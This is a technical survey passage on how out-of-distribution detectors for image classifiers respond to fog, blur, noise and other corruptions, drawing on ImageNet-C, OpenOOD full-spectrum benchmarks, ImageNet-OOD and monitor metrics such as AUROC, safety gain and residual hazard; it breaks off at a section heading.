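# How weather, lighting and sensor faults degrade out-of-distribution detectors

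## Out-of-distribution detectors, image corruption and what counts as an error

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector checks whether an input to a machine-learning model resembles the data the model was trained on. It runs alongside the model and raises an alarm when the resemblance is poor, so that a person, a backup system or a cautious default such as braking can take over. Engineers want this check because a neural network returns an answer for every input, often with high confidence even when it is wrong. For example, a classifier trained on ten kinds of animal will label a photograph of a car as one of the ten.

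Outdoor cameras can capture familiar scenes in unfamiliar conditions, such as a known street in fog, a runway in flat evening light or a road sign through a wet lens. The correct answer is the same as on a clear day, but the pixels differ, and the model may or may not still get it right. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can therefore fail in two ways. It can reject images that the model gets right, and it can accept mildly degraded images that the model gets wrong. How often it does either depends partly on its design and partly on what people decide, before testing, that it should flag.

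A monitor is any component that watches a model at run time and can reject its output or raise an alarm. An OOD detector is one kind of monitor.

### Scores, thresholds and alarms

Most OOD detectors reduce an input x to a single number S(x), which rises as the input looks less like the training data. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of these detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) raise an alarm only if S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is the threshold. Some papers flip the sign so that low scores trigger the alarm, but the rule is otherwise the same.

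Engineers usually set λ using only normal data, because they can't collect examples of every unexpected input. They score a set of ordinary images and choose λ so that only a chosen share of them would trigger the alarm. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives 1% as an example, while *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) uses 30% in one deliberately conservative experiment. This procedure fixes the alarm rate for ordinary images only. Fog changes the scores, so engineers find out what share of foggy images scores above λ only after they have set it.

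The usual baseline score is maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the classifier's confidence in its top class. A classifier's last layer produces one raw value per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. MSP is the largest of these probabilities, and a low value suggests that the image is out-of-distribution. Two related scores use the logits directly. Maximum logit is the largest logit, and the energy score combines all the logits as −log Σ exp(z_k), where z_k is the logit for class k. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so if an image lowers every logit by the same amount, MSP doesn't change, but the energy score rises, which indicates that the image is more likely to be out-of-distribution.

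Other scores measure distance in feature space, where each image is represented by its features, the list of numbers a network computes before its last layer. The Mahalanobis score fits Gaussian distributions to the features of the training images and measures how far a new image lies from them. A change in the features adds little to this score if it is along a direction in which the training features already vary widely. Nearest-neighbour scores use the distance to the closest training images, which doesn't require assuming a particular distribution for the features.

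Other detectors don't use the monitored model at all. An autoencoder is a network trained on normal images to compress and rebuild them. An image counts as suspicious if the difference between the original and the rebuilt version (the reconstruction error) is large. Dario and colleagues use a simpler method that computes each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. They fit a beta distribution to each statistic over the training set and flag any image with a value in the extreme tails. This kind of monitor has no information about what the image shows, so it would miss a cow on the runway if all four statistics were in the normal range.

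Dario and colleagues would reserve the term "OOD monitor" for methods that use only the input. They argue that an alarm based on the network's features or outputs is ambiguous because it may come from an unusual input or from the network misinterpreting an ordinary one. Most of the literature calls all these methods OOD detectors.

### Covariate shift, semantic shift and two meanings of "near"

A covariate shift changes how the input looks but not the correct answer, as when fog covers a known road. A semantic shift changes what the image contains, as when a horse appears on the road and the model has learned only vehicles and pedestrians. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines both formally. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images differs between training and test, P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), but the probability of each label given the image does not, P_train(y|x)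 = P_test(y|x). Under semantic shift, the test labels have no overlap with the training labels.

The distinction works well for thin fog but poorly for thick fog, because enough degradation removes the information that the label refers to. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show a small photograph of a dog at rising levels of artificial brightness and ask whether the last, nearly washed-out version is still a dog. The dataset still labels it a dog, but mostly because the label is carried over from the original photograph.

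Researchers also sort shifts into near and far, but the definitions vary between papers. With CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues define nearness by similarity of content, so other photographs of objects are near, while digits, textures and scenery are far. ImageNet, the standard photograph collection with 1,000 classes, is too varied for this division, so they sort its test sets by how difficult they are for OOD detectors. In work on weather, a near shift is more naturally a slight change in appearance, such as a thin haze over a training scene. A road in dense fog is then far in appearance, even though its content is unchanged.

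OOD inputs that are closer to the training data are not always harder to detect. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested OOD detectors on skin-lesion photographs with ink marks on the skin. The Mahalanobis score detected red ink much better than black ink, although red is closer to the colour of the lesions. They attribute the gap to the way the score discounts high-variance directions, along which much of the colour variation lies.

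### ImageNet-C, the standard set of corruptions

Researchers study covariate shift under controlled conditions by using algorithms to degrade ordinary photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard collection, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities.

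| Group | Types | Typical real cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, frosted windows, a fast-moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens or window, mist, daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelate, JPEG | Lighting and object colour, local stretching, low resolution, compression |

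An algorithm for random cloud patterns generates the fog, with a different pattern for each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the dataset only for testing and advise against training on these corruptions.

The list covers outdoor conditions incompletely. It includes snow, frost and fog but not rain, and it varies brightness and contrast but has no type for night scenes or sun glare. Guerin and colleagues did include sun flare among twelve perturbations in a driving simulator, and one of their example frames shows a pedestrian detector missing the pedestrian when the flare is present. Camera faults appear in the list mainly as noise and blur. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) adds 16 failures from a separate benchmark of real cameras, including an obstructed lens, a broken sensor and faults in the cable that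 carries the image. Some of these degrade an object detector abruptly, in ways the usual corruptions represent poorly.

Severity levels are labels within one type of corruption and a poor unit for comparing different types, such as fog and blur. Becker and colleagues applied the same corruptions to photographs from COCO, an object-detection dataset, and measured how much each level altered the image. At severity 3, PSNR, a pixel-by-pixel measure where lower means more damage, is 26.7 decibels for JPEG compression, 15.8 for Gaussian noise and 12.3 for fog. Fog is therefore the harshest of the three on PSNR, but noise is clearly harsher than fog on LPIPS, a learned measure of perceived difference. Higher levels don't always do more damage even within one type, since frost at severity 4 is slightly milder on PSNR than at severity 3. Images at severity 5 may not be a fair test at all, and *SwordBench*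 (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, leaves that level out because it alters the pictures too drastically.

Whether ImageNet-C is a distribution shift depends on the training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that image collections scraped from the web already contain plenty of blur and compression, so most of ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types are no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on those collections. For a classifier trained only on clean ImageNet photographs, ImageNet-C is still a shift, as Hendrycks and Dietterich intended. It remains in wide use, and the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) lists it among the field's benchmarks.

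### Three answers to what a monitor should flag

Whether a monitor's alarm is an error depends on what the monitor is supposed to flag. Suppose a classifier trained on clear photographs, including some of dogs, labels a photograph of a dog in light fog "dog", and the monitor raises an alarm. If the monitor should flag anything unlike the training data, the alarm is right, because the training set had no fog. If it should flag only new content, the alarm is wrong, because dogs are a known class. If it should flag only inputs that the classifier gets wrong, the alarm is also wrong, because the label is correct. If a weaker classifier labelled the same photograph "wolf", the alarm would be right under this last definition, and the other two judgments would not change.

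Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) count normal images distorted by added noise or raised contrast as OOD in *Monitizer*, a tool for building and comparing monitors. They do this as a precaution, because a network's behaviour on unfamiliar data is unpredictable and its answer is therefore unreliable, whatever its confidence. Anthony and colleagues take a more limited position for medicine. They want an input flagged when a covariate shift hides the cues a diagnosis needs, because a correct label is then a matter of luck. They accept that other corruptions are benign and that nobody has a universal boundary between the two kinds.

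The weak point of this position is that it sets no boundary between normal and out-of-distribution images, and the training data alone do not determine one. In the brightness example from Guérin and colleagues, the classifier is right on 93.7% of the original images, and on 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at three rising levels of brightness. Treating the mildest level as out-of-distribution means rejecting many images that the model classifies correctly, while treating it as normal means accepting an error rate about three times as high as on the original images.

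Zhang and colleagues take the new-content view that a good system should recognise a blurry dog as a dog. They test this with full-spectrum detection, in which corrupted or restyled images of known classes count as normal and only new classes should raise the alarm. This setting proved hard for every method they tried. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues similarly that, for many applications, a model that copes with mild changes is more useful than an alarm about them. That is sensible as long as the model does cope. When it fails in fog, the absence of an alarm still counts as a success on this view, which is hard to accept in a car.

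Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's purpose is to stop wrong predictions, so tests should measure how well it does that. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and the ideal monitor rejects everything outside that set. Such a test is usually called failure detection, and Yang and colleagues report that no modern OOD detector beats plain MSP on it. This definition of scope is unambiguous, and anyone with labelled images can apply it. However, each result applies to only one model and may not hold if that model is replaced.

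For weather and camera faults, the model-error view seems the most useful of the three, because a correct answer usually exists and the operator is harmed when the model misses it. The objection about lucky guesses is much weaker over many images, because if fog has removed the evidence, accuracy in that fog will be low and only a small share of the answers will be lucky.

### Harmful and harmless shift

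That suggests judging a condition as a whole, as well as single images. A shift is harmful if the monitored model makes more errors under it than on normal data, and harmless otherwise. The monitor may or may not flag each kind of shift, which gives four cases.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful shift | Warranted: fog hides the runway and the monitor rejects the image | Dangerous: the model misreads a hazy scene and the monitor accepts it |
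| Harmless shift | Wasteful: the model reads the hazy scene well and the monitor rejects it | Correct: the model copes and carries on |

Detectors can easily flag shifts that do little harm to accuracy, and not only with images. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, four datasets had a shift that lowered the model's accuracy by less than the study's harm threshold of about 4.8 percentage points. Nearest-neighbour, Mahalanobis, energy and MSP scores all separated the shifted data from the normal data strongly. A small loss of accuracy limits how the data shift only in the region where the model errs. Elsewhere, the data can shift any distance without lowering accuracy, and the scores respond to that distance.

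Harm is a property of a condition, such as fog, whereas false alarms and misses concern single inputs. A false alarm occurs when the monitor rejects an input that the model handles correctly, and a miss occurs when the monitor accepts one that the model gets wrong. Even in harmful fog, a model may get most images right, so a monitor that rejects every foggy image would still produce many false alarms.

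### Measuring a monitor

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no threshold, but for the same reason it is little help to an operator who wants to know how many alarms to expect.

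FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, so lower is better. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of normal images the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD images. Yang and colleagues treat normal images as positive, which makes FPR95 the share of OOD images the detector accepts as normal when it accepts 95% of normal images. AUROC is the same under either convention, but FPR95 is not.

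Both measures also depend on what a detector should flag, which is disputed. Reacting strongly to fog raises a score's AUROC when foggy images are the OOD class, but lowers it in a full-spectrum test, where they count as normal.

Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost deal with consequences instead. Guerin and colleagues introduced them in a general form, as changes in expected safety and in progress on the mission. Dario and colleagues simplify them to shares of all n images in a test:

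- Safety gain = (images the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects) / n
- Residual hazard = (images the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts) / n
- Availability cost = (images the model gets right and the monitor rejects) / n

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, because the monitor either catches or misses each error. Residual hazard divided by the error rate is the miss rate. Availability cost divided by the share of correct outputs is the false-alarm rate.

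In a hypothetical set of 1,000 foggy images, the model gets 100 wrong. The monitor rejects 300 images, including 40 of the 100 the model gets wrong.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Model right | 260 | 640 | 900 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The safety gain is 0.04, the residual hazard 0.06 and the availability cost 0.26. The miss rate is 60% (60 of 100 errors), and the false-alarm rate is 29% (260 of 900 correct predictions). The monitor is poor, because rejecting 300 images at random would catch about 30 errors, only about ten fewer than it catches. The model is wrong on 8.6% of the images the monitor accepts, compared with 10% of all images without a monitor.

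Under the other two views, the same 300 alarms count differently. If every foggy image should trigger an alarm, all 300 alarms are correct and the monitor missed 700 images. If only new objects should trigger one, and the images contain none, all 300 alarms are false.

Scoring a monitor on model errors can overstate how well it works as part of a larger system. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulated drives in which a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, with various faults in the camera image. Their monitor checked the image's contrast and the consistency of the detected boxes, and stopped the car if it found any anomaly. When they scored the monitor frame by frame on the pedestrian detector's errors, it had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. When they scored it on accidents and on how long the car kept moving, it prevented half of the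 accidents, but its availability cost rose to 0.80 because a single alarm ended the drive.

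## Detectors tested on corrupted ImageNet photographs

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) built the first benchmarks that count altered images of known classes as normal. For one of them, they trained a small classifier on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested how well OOD detectors could tell digits from other images, such as the pictures of clothing in FashionMNIST. With only MNIST digits as normal images, maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an AUROC of 99.44% and the energy score 99.90%. When they added scanned digits (USPS) and digits from photographs of house numbers (SVHN) to the normal images, AUROC fell to 39.71% for MSP and 37.64% for energy.

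An AUROC below 50% means that the detector usually finds the normal image more suspicious than the clothing. The added digits are responsible, as a short calculation shows. AUROC is an average over pairs of images, so its value for a mixed pool of normal images is a weighted average of its values for the parts:

AUROC(pool) = w × AUROC(clean) + (1 − w) × AUROC(shifted)

Here w is the share of clean images in the pool. The test had 10,000 clean digits and 35,330 shifted ones, so w is 0.22. The MSP figures then imply an AUROC of about 23% on the shifted digits alone.

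The original test was easy because the clothing images differed from the MNIST digits in style as well as content. Yang, Zhou and Liu took the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, which reflect style and hardly depend on content. A score based only on these statistics separated the clothing from the digits with an AUROC of 99.94%, better than any of the established methods.

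SEM corrects for style by subtracting it from the score. It assumes that an image's features consist of a content part x_s and an independent style part x_n, so that p(x) = p(x_s) p(x_n) and log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n). It estimates p(x) from the network's last features and p(x_n) from the first-layer statistics. In the full-spectrum test, SEM reached 80.20% on clothing. In the original test, where style was a useful clue, it did worse than the older methods, scoring 77.26% against images of textures, compared with 99.34% for MSP. The independence assumption is also doubtful for bad weather, because dense fog both changes an image's style and hides its content.

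### The ImageNet benchmark

OpenOOD v1.5, which Zhang and colleagues first posted in 2023, applies the same idea to ordinary photographs. It supports about 40 methods, though not all of them run on the full ImageNet. The main classifier is ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and the clean normal images are 45,000 ImageNet validation photographs.

The images of new classes form two groups, one near in content to the ImageNet classes and one far from them. The near group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 photographs from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-checked photographs. The far group contains iNaturalist (plant and animal species), Textures, and OpenImage-O, a varied set of web photographs.

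In the standard test, where all the normal images are clean, ASH scores best on the far group. It removes most of the network's last-layer activations and adjusts the rest before scoring. Its AUROC is 95.74% on the far group and 78.17% on the near group. Some gap is expected because Zhang and colleagues sorted the sets by how hard they had proved to be, but this one is large enough that a good result on the far group is only weak evidence of a good result on the near group.

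The full-spectrum test keeps the same new classes and adds 50,000 shifted images of known classes to the normal pool:

- 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, spread evenly over its 15 corruption types and five severities
- 30,000 images from ImageNet-R, which shows known objects as sketches, paintings, cartoons and the like
- 10,000 images from ImageNet-V2, a fresh collection of ordinary photographs of the same classes

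Most methods lose more than ten points of AUROC on near content. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) lists full-spectrum scores for more than 20 methods on each set of new classes, and the averages below are calculated from those scores. The last column uses the weighted average above, with w = 45,000/95,000.

| Method | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Near, shifted images alone |
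|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.23 | 72.32 | 76.02 | 60.79 | 47 |
| Energy | 89.47 | 73.37 | 75.89 | 56.61 | 39 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.18 | 76.02 | 71.10 | 51.82 | 34 |
| Mahalanobis | 74.25 | 67.02 | 55.44 | 46.03 | 38 |
| ASH | 95.74 | 86.74 | 78.17 | 60.52 | 45 |

On the shifted images, all five methods do worse than chance at detecting near content. The nearest-neighbour score does worst, rating a corrupted or redrawn picture of a known object as more unusual than a clean photograph of an unknown one in about two comparisons out of three. Energy loses 19 points on near content, while MSP loses only 15. This would make sense if shifted images lower all the logits together, because such a change does not affect MSP.

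MOS, which trains the network on classes arranged in a two-level hierarchy, loses the least. Its score on near content drops from 72.85% to 66.17%, which implies about 60% on the shifted images alone. But MOS starts from a lower score than MSP, and its network is less accurate on clean photographs (72.81%, compared with 76.18%).

### Why a different threshold does not help

In the full-spectrum test, shifted known objects and new objects have scores in the same range, so a threshold λ high enough to accept the shifted known objects also accepts many of the new ones. Raising λ works for an operator who gets too many alarms in fog if foggy images of known objects score higher than clear ones but still lower than new objects, because λ can then be set between the foggy images and the new objects.

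When MSP is set to catch 95% of the new objects in NINCO, it also flags 57% of the clean ImageNet photographs, which is already a poor result. Including the shifted images raises this false positive rate to 72%, so the rate for the shifted images alone must be about 86%. Adding foggy photographs to the images used to set the threshold λ would only change the balance between missed new objects and false positives. To reduce one without increasing the other, engineers have to change the score or the network.

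### How many of the alarms are really false

Zhang and colleagues see the drop as a defect of the detectors, because a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. They also argue that if a system withholds its answer whenever the detector flags an image, it loses the benefit of a classifier that can handle altered images.

That argument applies only when the classifier still labels the shifted images correctly, and here it mostly doesn't. ResNet-50 is right on 76.18% of the clean images and 54.35% of the enlarged pool, which, given the sizes of the sets, implies an accuracy of about 35% on the shifted images. It gets roughly 32,600 of the 50,000 shifted images wrong, and these make up three quarters of all its errors. A monitor that rejected every shifted image would score very badly on the full-spectrum measure, yet almost two thirds of those rejections would stop a wrong answer.

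Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the classifier's own confidence, and an operator would want it to be low when the classifier is wrong. The full-spectrum measure penalises low confidence equally whether the answer is right or wrong, which is a strong reason not to read the drop as a count of needless alarms.

Rejecting a corrupted image is reasonable when the classifier mislabels it, but rejecting all the shifted images would also discard about 17,400 correct answers, and the detectors' scores don't separate these well from the errors. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky) found that a threshold that rejects most new objects also rejects a significant portion of the corrupted images that the classifier labels correctly. Under the rule used in *TrustLoRA* (2025), a monitor should reject new classes and any image of a known class that the classifier gets wrong. This is still hard,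 because the confidence scores of right and wrong predictions overlap under covariate shift.

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) credits Averly and Chao with a similar rule, based on the model's predictions. Other researchers still count every shifted image as OOD. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R as shifts that a detector should find.

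### How much of the drop comes from weather

Few images in the enlarged pool show weather effects. The 10,000 ImageNet-C images are spread over 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, so about 670 show fog, or 0.7% of the pool. Snow, frost, fog and brightness together make up less than 3%. ImageNet-R contributes almost a third of the pool and 60% of the shifted images, so the drop mainly reflects how detectors respond to drawings and other renditions.

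OpenOOD's smaller benchmark, which uses 200 ImageNet classes, supports this. Its normal pool keeps all 30,000 ImageNet-R images, while the other sets shrink to about a fifth of their size, so renditions make up roughly 70% of the pool. MSP's AUROC on near content falls 29 points, from 83% to 54%, compared with 15 points on the full benchmark. The smaller benchmark also uses a smaller network, ResNet-18, so the mix of images may not be the only cause of the larger drop.

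The accuracy objection also applies unevenly to the three added sets. In *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) tested a newer network on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. It correctly classified 94.04% of clean images, 86.45% of ImageNet-V2, 76.20% of ImageNet-C and 44.84% of ImageNet-R. A monitor that rejected images at random would therefore stop an error in more than half of its alarms on the renditions in ImageNet-R, but would interrupt a correct answer in about three quarters of its alarms on the corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C. For a classifier this good, Zhang and colleagues' reading holds up fairly well on the corrupted photographs, although these are the smaller part of their test.

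In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) report AUROC for each set separately. They tested nine methods based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 500 known and 500 new by splitting groups of closely related labels, so the dalmatian, for example, is known and the Great Pyrenees, another dog, is new. Their full-spectrum benchmark, ImageNet-FS-X, applies the same division to ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C.

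Adding the shifted sets lowered the nine methods' AUROC by 3.7 to 7.3 points. The best method, NegPrompt, fell from 80.95% to 75.14%. Every method did best on the original photographs and worst on ImageNet-C, where AUROC was more than 20 points lower. Corruption is therefore the most damaging of the three shifts per image, but this is hard to see in the overall score because corrupted images make up a small share of the pool.

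These 20 points measure something different from the drop in OpenOOD. In ImageNet-FS-X the new objects are corrupted too, so reacting to blur or fog neither helps nor hurts a detector. The corruption instead hurts it by removing the detail that distinguishes one breed of dog from another. In OpenOOD the new objects stay clean, and a detector that reacts to blur scores a blurred dog as more unfamiliar than they are. An outdoor camera in fog is closer to ImageNet-FS-X, since the fog covers known and unknown objects alike. OpenOOD matches the situation of a monitor whose threshold engineers chose in clear weather.

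Images labelled as shifted in a benchmark may also be no less familiar to the model being tested than the unshifted ones. Noda and colleagues built another benchmark from wildlife-camera and satellite images, and counted images from new camera locations or later years as shifted. The CLIP methods that used no training images from the benchmark did better on the shifted images than on the unshifted ones. CLIP had not been trained on either group, so neither was its normal data.

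### What augmentation recovers

Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its training images. One such method, AugMix, applies several random chains of simple distortions to a photograph and blends the results. Zhang and colleagues tested six augmentation methods and found that they helped most when paired with certain detection scores. The best pair for detecting out-of-distribution images that resemble the training data was AugMix with SHE, a score that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class.

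| Training | MSP, near / far | SHE, near / far | Accuracy on the enlarged pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.79 / 72.32 | 61.21 / 83.04 | 54.35 |
| AugMix | 63.14 / 74.62 | 69.66 / 83.06 | 57.46 |

SHE's score on near content drops 12.6 points from the standard to the full-spectrum test, and training with AugMix recovers 8.5 of those points. Part of that may be a general improvement, since AugMix also raises ASH from 78.17% to 82.16% on near content in the standard test. AugMix does not improve SHE's score on far content. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images make the network rely more on features of the object and less on incidental ones such as fine texture.

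AugMix also raises the classifier's accuracy on the shifted images from about 35% to about 39%. This modest gain matters more under the model-error view.

Data augmentation can make bad weather harder to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* points out that augmentation and network design both aim to keep predictions the same when fog or blur changes an image. The better they succeed, the less the predictions reveal about those changes. An engineer who wants a classifier both to cope with fog and to detect it will probably need a separate signal for detection.

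### Results from 2026

Newer methods and networks score higher, but their scores still drop in the full-spectrum test. Dai and colleagues divide an image into six parts, predict a class for each, and check whether that combination of classes occurred in the training images. On DINOv2, a network trained on a large image collection without labels, their method averages 87.75% over the five sets of new classes in the standard test and 77.40% in the full-spectrum test. The energy score on the same network falls from 80.57% to 66.54%. SSB-hard remains the hardest set, with the new method scoring 58.25%.

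It is less clear whether a better pretrained network helps by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2 outperformed a conventionally trained network of the same type in every standard and full-spectrum comparison they made. Dai and colleagues retrained the last layer of both networks and found that, in full-spectrum tests, the maximum-logit score performed slightly worse on DINOv2 (67.66%) than on the conventional network (68.21%).

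Guglielmo and Masana propose a score that replaces an image's sorted activations with the average profile of the training data. It needs no tuning and works on many kinds of network, but on ResNet-50 in the full-spectrum test it averages 70.25%, below the older ASH's 76.25%. Their results for individual sets also show that performance depends heavily on what the new objects are. With the shifted images in the pool, the nearest-neighbour score still reaches 90.29% against Textures, but only 43.78% against SSB-hard.

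## What detectors respond to: image style or new objects

Photographs of unknown objects often differ from the training images in appearance as well as content, as the clothing images did from the handwritten digits. To isolate the effect of content, Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD, a set of 31,807 photographs that look much like an ImageNet classifier's training images but show objects that are new to it.

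### New objects with a familiar appearance

The photographs come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that also supplied ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so both sets were collected the same way. To exclude categories that only seem new, Yang and colleagues removed the 1,000 known classes and every category above or below one of them in WordNet, the hierarchy of words behind the labels. They removed "frozen dessert", for example, because it includes ice cream, a known class. They also removed all living things, because WordNet classifies them inconsistently and doesn't, for instance, list cattle under herbivores.

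They also excluded categories that a classifier could reasonably treat as variants of a known class. For example, a network trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is hardly new to it. Finally, they spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, which ruled out pairs such as viola and violin, and another six hours removing mislabelled images.

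On ImageNet-OOD, newer scores lose most of their advantage over maximum softmax probability (MSP). ViM measures the part of an image's features that lies outside the main directions of the training features, and adds it to the classifier's outputs as an extra logit. Averaged over 13 convolutional networks, ViM has an AUROC of 88.9% on the web photographs of OpenImage-O, compared with 84.6% for MSP, but both score 79.8% on ImageNet-OOD. A version of ASH falls from 90.1% to 79.5%. Yang and colleagues found that, among the images on which these scores disagree most with MSP, ViM tends to flag pictures that resemble textures and ASH tends to flag pictures of text.

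### Restyled objects at the same visual distance

New objects might still be harder to detect than restyled ones only because they look more like the training images. Yang and colleagues checked this by measuring each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet photograph, using features from a separate network trained without labels on PASS, another photograph collection. They then split ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) each into 100 groups by distance, and computed how well OOD detectors separated each group from ordinary ImageNet images.

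At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct (which caps unusually large activations before scoring) detected restyled known objects better than new objects. Yang and colleagues fitted a straight line to AUROC against distance for each dataset. For energy, the 95% confidence interval for the line's intercept was 0.85 to 0.874 on restyled objects and about 0.755 to 0.779 on new ones. For MSP, the two intervals overlapped.

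The result depends on one network's measure of distance. The extra alarms may still be useful, because ResNet-50 misclassifies most of ImageNet-R.

One photograph of an ostrich shows the same sensitivity in a case where the classifier copes with the change. MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all rated the original photograph as more normal than 99% of the images of new objects in ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues then zoomed in on the bird. The classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, and MSP still rated it as more normal than 95.3% of the new objects. That share fell to 83.7% with energy, 61.6% with ViM and 61.4% with ReAct. With ViM or ReAct, a threshold set to reject 75% of the new objects would also reject the zoomed ostrich. A single photograph can only illustrate the problem, but zooming is a much milder change than turning a photograph into a drawing.

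### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has not learned from any images. Yang and colleagues argue that no data can be in-distribution for it, so any OOD score computed from it should perform at chance (50% AUROC). They tested seven scores on five randomly initialised ResNet-50 networks, using ImageNet-OOD, ImageNet-R and the most severe blur and noise from ImageNet-C.

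The AUROC for the new objects in ImageNet-OOD was near 50%, as expected. But blurred photographs still scored as less normal than clean ones, with an AUROC above 50%, and noisy photographs scored as more normal, with an AUROC below 50%. The renditions in ImageNet-R also tended to score as more normal. Two other kinds of random network gave similar results, except for ViM on one of them.

Part of the response to blur and noise must therefore come from how pixel statistics affect activations, because these networks have learned nothing that could cause it. Yang and colleagues don't identify a mechanism, but a likely one is the size of the activations. Blur evens out neighbouring pixels, so random filters respond more weakly and the logits end up smaller and closer together. MSP, maximum logit and energy all score such an image as unfamiliar. Noise has the opposite effect because it adds variation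 between neighbouring pixels. The direction of the response then depends on the corruption and has little to do with how far the image is from any training data.

Trained networks also show this dependence on simple image statistics. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) recorded the largest activation at four depths of a small network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. New classes from CIFAR-10 differed from the known ones only in the later layers, whereas photographs of house numbers, which have very different textures and colours, already differed in the early layers. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) compared several OOD scores on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images with each image's compressed PNG size, a rough measure of complexity. All the scores except the paper's own depended strongly on file size.

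Whether an OOD detector flags a degraded image or accepts it as normal can also depend on the type of detector. In *Novelty Detection Via Blurring*, Choi and Chung (2019) found that detectors based on variational autoencoders tend to accept blurred images as normal.

The random-network test is less convincing for nearest-neighbour, Mahalanobis and ViM scores, because these compare an image's features with those of the training images. Even random features have a typical range on ordinary photographs, and a blurred photograph may fall outside it. The test also can't show how much of a trained network's response comes from its architecture. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a trained ResNet-50 gave ImageNet-C images higher anomaly scores than clean ones on average, but the separation was modest, with an AUROC of 64.6% for MSP and 68.1% for energy.

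### New objects among corrupted photographs

Full-spectrum tests mix clean and altered images of known classes. Yang and colleagues instead used only corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C as the normal class, and ImageNet-OOD for the new objects. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the 13 networks, except in the column on rejected photographs. That column gives the share of correctly classified corrupted photographs that a monitor would discard if its threshold rejected 75% of the new objects.

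| Method | New objects among clean photographs | New objects among corrupted photographs | Correct corrupted photographs rejected | Failure detection with corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8 | 55.5 | 53.6 | 80.8 |
| Maximum logit | 80.5 | 52.3 | 65.6 | 76.9 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 51.5 | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 46.4 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 43.6 | 91.7 | 57.1 |
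| Nearest neighbour | 59.3 | 39.7 | 92.3 | 51.9 |

MSP is only slightly better than guessing at picking out new objects among corrupted photographs. The nearest-neighbour score is worse than guessing, because about 60% of the time it ranks a corrupted photograph of a known object as more unusual than a photograph of a new one.

The classifier labels all the rejected photographs correctly, so these alarms are also false under the model-error view. At the same threshold, MSP rejects only 18% of the clean photographs that the classifier labels correctly, so corruption roughly triples its false-alarm rate. ViM's rate rises from 22.2% to 85.3%, which would make it nearly useless in conditions like these. The figures pool different corruptions, so the rates for fog or snow alone could be higher or lower.

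### Why plain confidence is better at finding errors

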